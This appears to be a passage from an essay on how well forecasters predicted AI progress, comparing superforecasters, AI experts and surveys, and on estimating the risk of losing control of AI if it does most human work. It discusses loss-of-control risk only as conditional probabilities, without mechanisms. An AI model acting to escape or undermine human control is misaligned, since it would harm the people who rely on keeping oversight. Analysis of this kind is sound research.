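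Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This is some support for starting from a base rate. But the institute points out that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a disaster is always right until the first one happens, so its success on such questions is much like a record of no disasters so far.

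The institute had hoped short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk were close to zero. The comparison used only 38 questions and could have missed a modest relationship, but for now nobody can settle the argument by citing the more accurate forecasters.

Other evidence suggests that superforecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. In the first year, AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated AI scores on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

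Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

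The largest miss concerned famous open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that even that summer, the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 5 per cent.

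A survey of forecasts for 2025 had a milder result. The research group Epoch AI examined predictions of AI progress from 421 people. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7 per cent. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, they predicted 1.1 on a scale where human experts score 1, and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on a software repair test.

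These respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter about AI and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their success fits Todd's finding that the more enthusiastic forecasters came closest. It also weakens the idea that AI progress is unpredictable, because this group predicted a year of it quite well. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

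### From capabilities to control

All these results are mainly about what AI systems can do, whereas the base rate is about how societies absorb them. Forecasters who were right about capabilities were often wrong about absorption. In Epoch AI's survey, respondents underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 per cent did.

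Todd found that forecasts of little effect on employment and GDP had been correct so far, even though AI's abilities had grown much faster than most people predicted. We would expect this from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, but Kulveit and colleagues would also expect it at an early stage, so it does little to show which view is right.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found the same split in a well-known set of predictions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. The technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not, such as a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. Nardo attributes this to people being able to extend a line on a graph to predict what AI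 will be able to do, but having no such line for how voters or governments will react.

Several of Kokotajlo's errors were predictions of harm that did not happen, which is mildly encouraging. But they come from one person's view of how AI would affect public opinion, so they are closer to one wrong prediction than to several.

Faster progress in AI should still move a forecast about control, because many of the arguments share the premise that AI will come to do most human work. Suppose the chance of failure is 30 per cent if the premise is true, and only the base rate of 3.7 per cent if it is false. Raising the probability of the premise from 30 to 80 per cent then raises the overall probability of failure from 12 to 25 per cent. The assumed chance of failure if the premise is true matters even more. With the premise at 80 per cent, changing that chance to 10 per cent gives an overall probability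 of 9 per cent, and changing it to 50 per cent gives 41 per cent. Tests of mathematics or programming provide no evidence about which of these figures is right.

A forecast of what would happen if AI did most human work is conditional, and Alexander explains why conditional forecasts are hard to check. If the condition is never met, the forecast can't be scored. If it is met, something else may have caused the outcome. For example, voters may elect a new government because the economy is already bad, and a bad economy the following year would then make that government look responsible. Similarly, governments that automate early may be ones that already ignored their citizens.

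AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but according to Alexander they were significantly worse at conditional ones about a year ago. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the difference with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how often the change affects the outcome. These experiments could show how well forecasters separate causes from coincidences, but they cannot provide the missing evidence about how a real government would treat citizens whose work it no longer needed.
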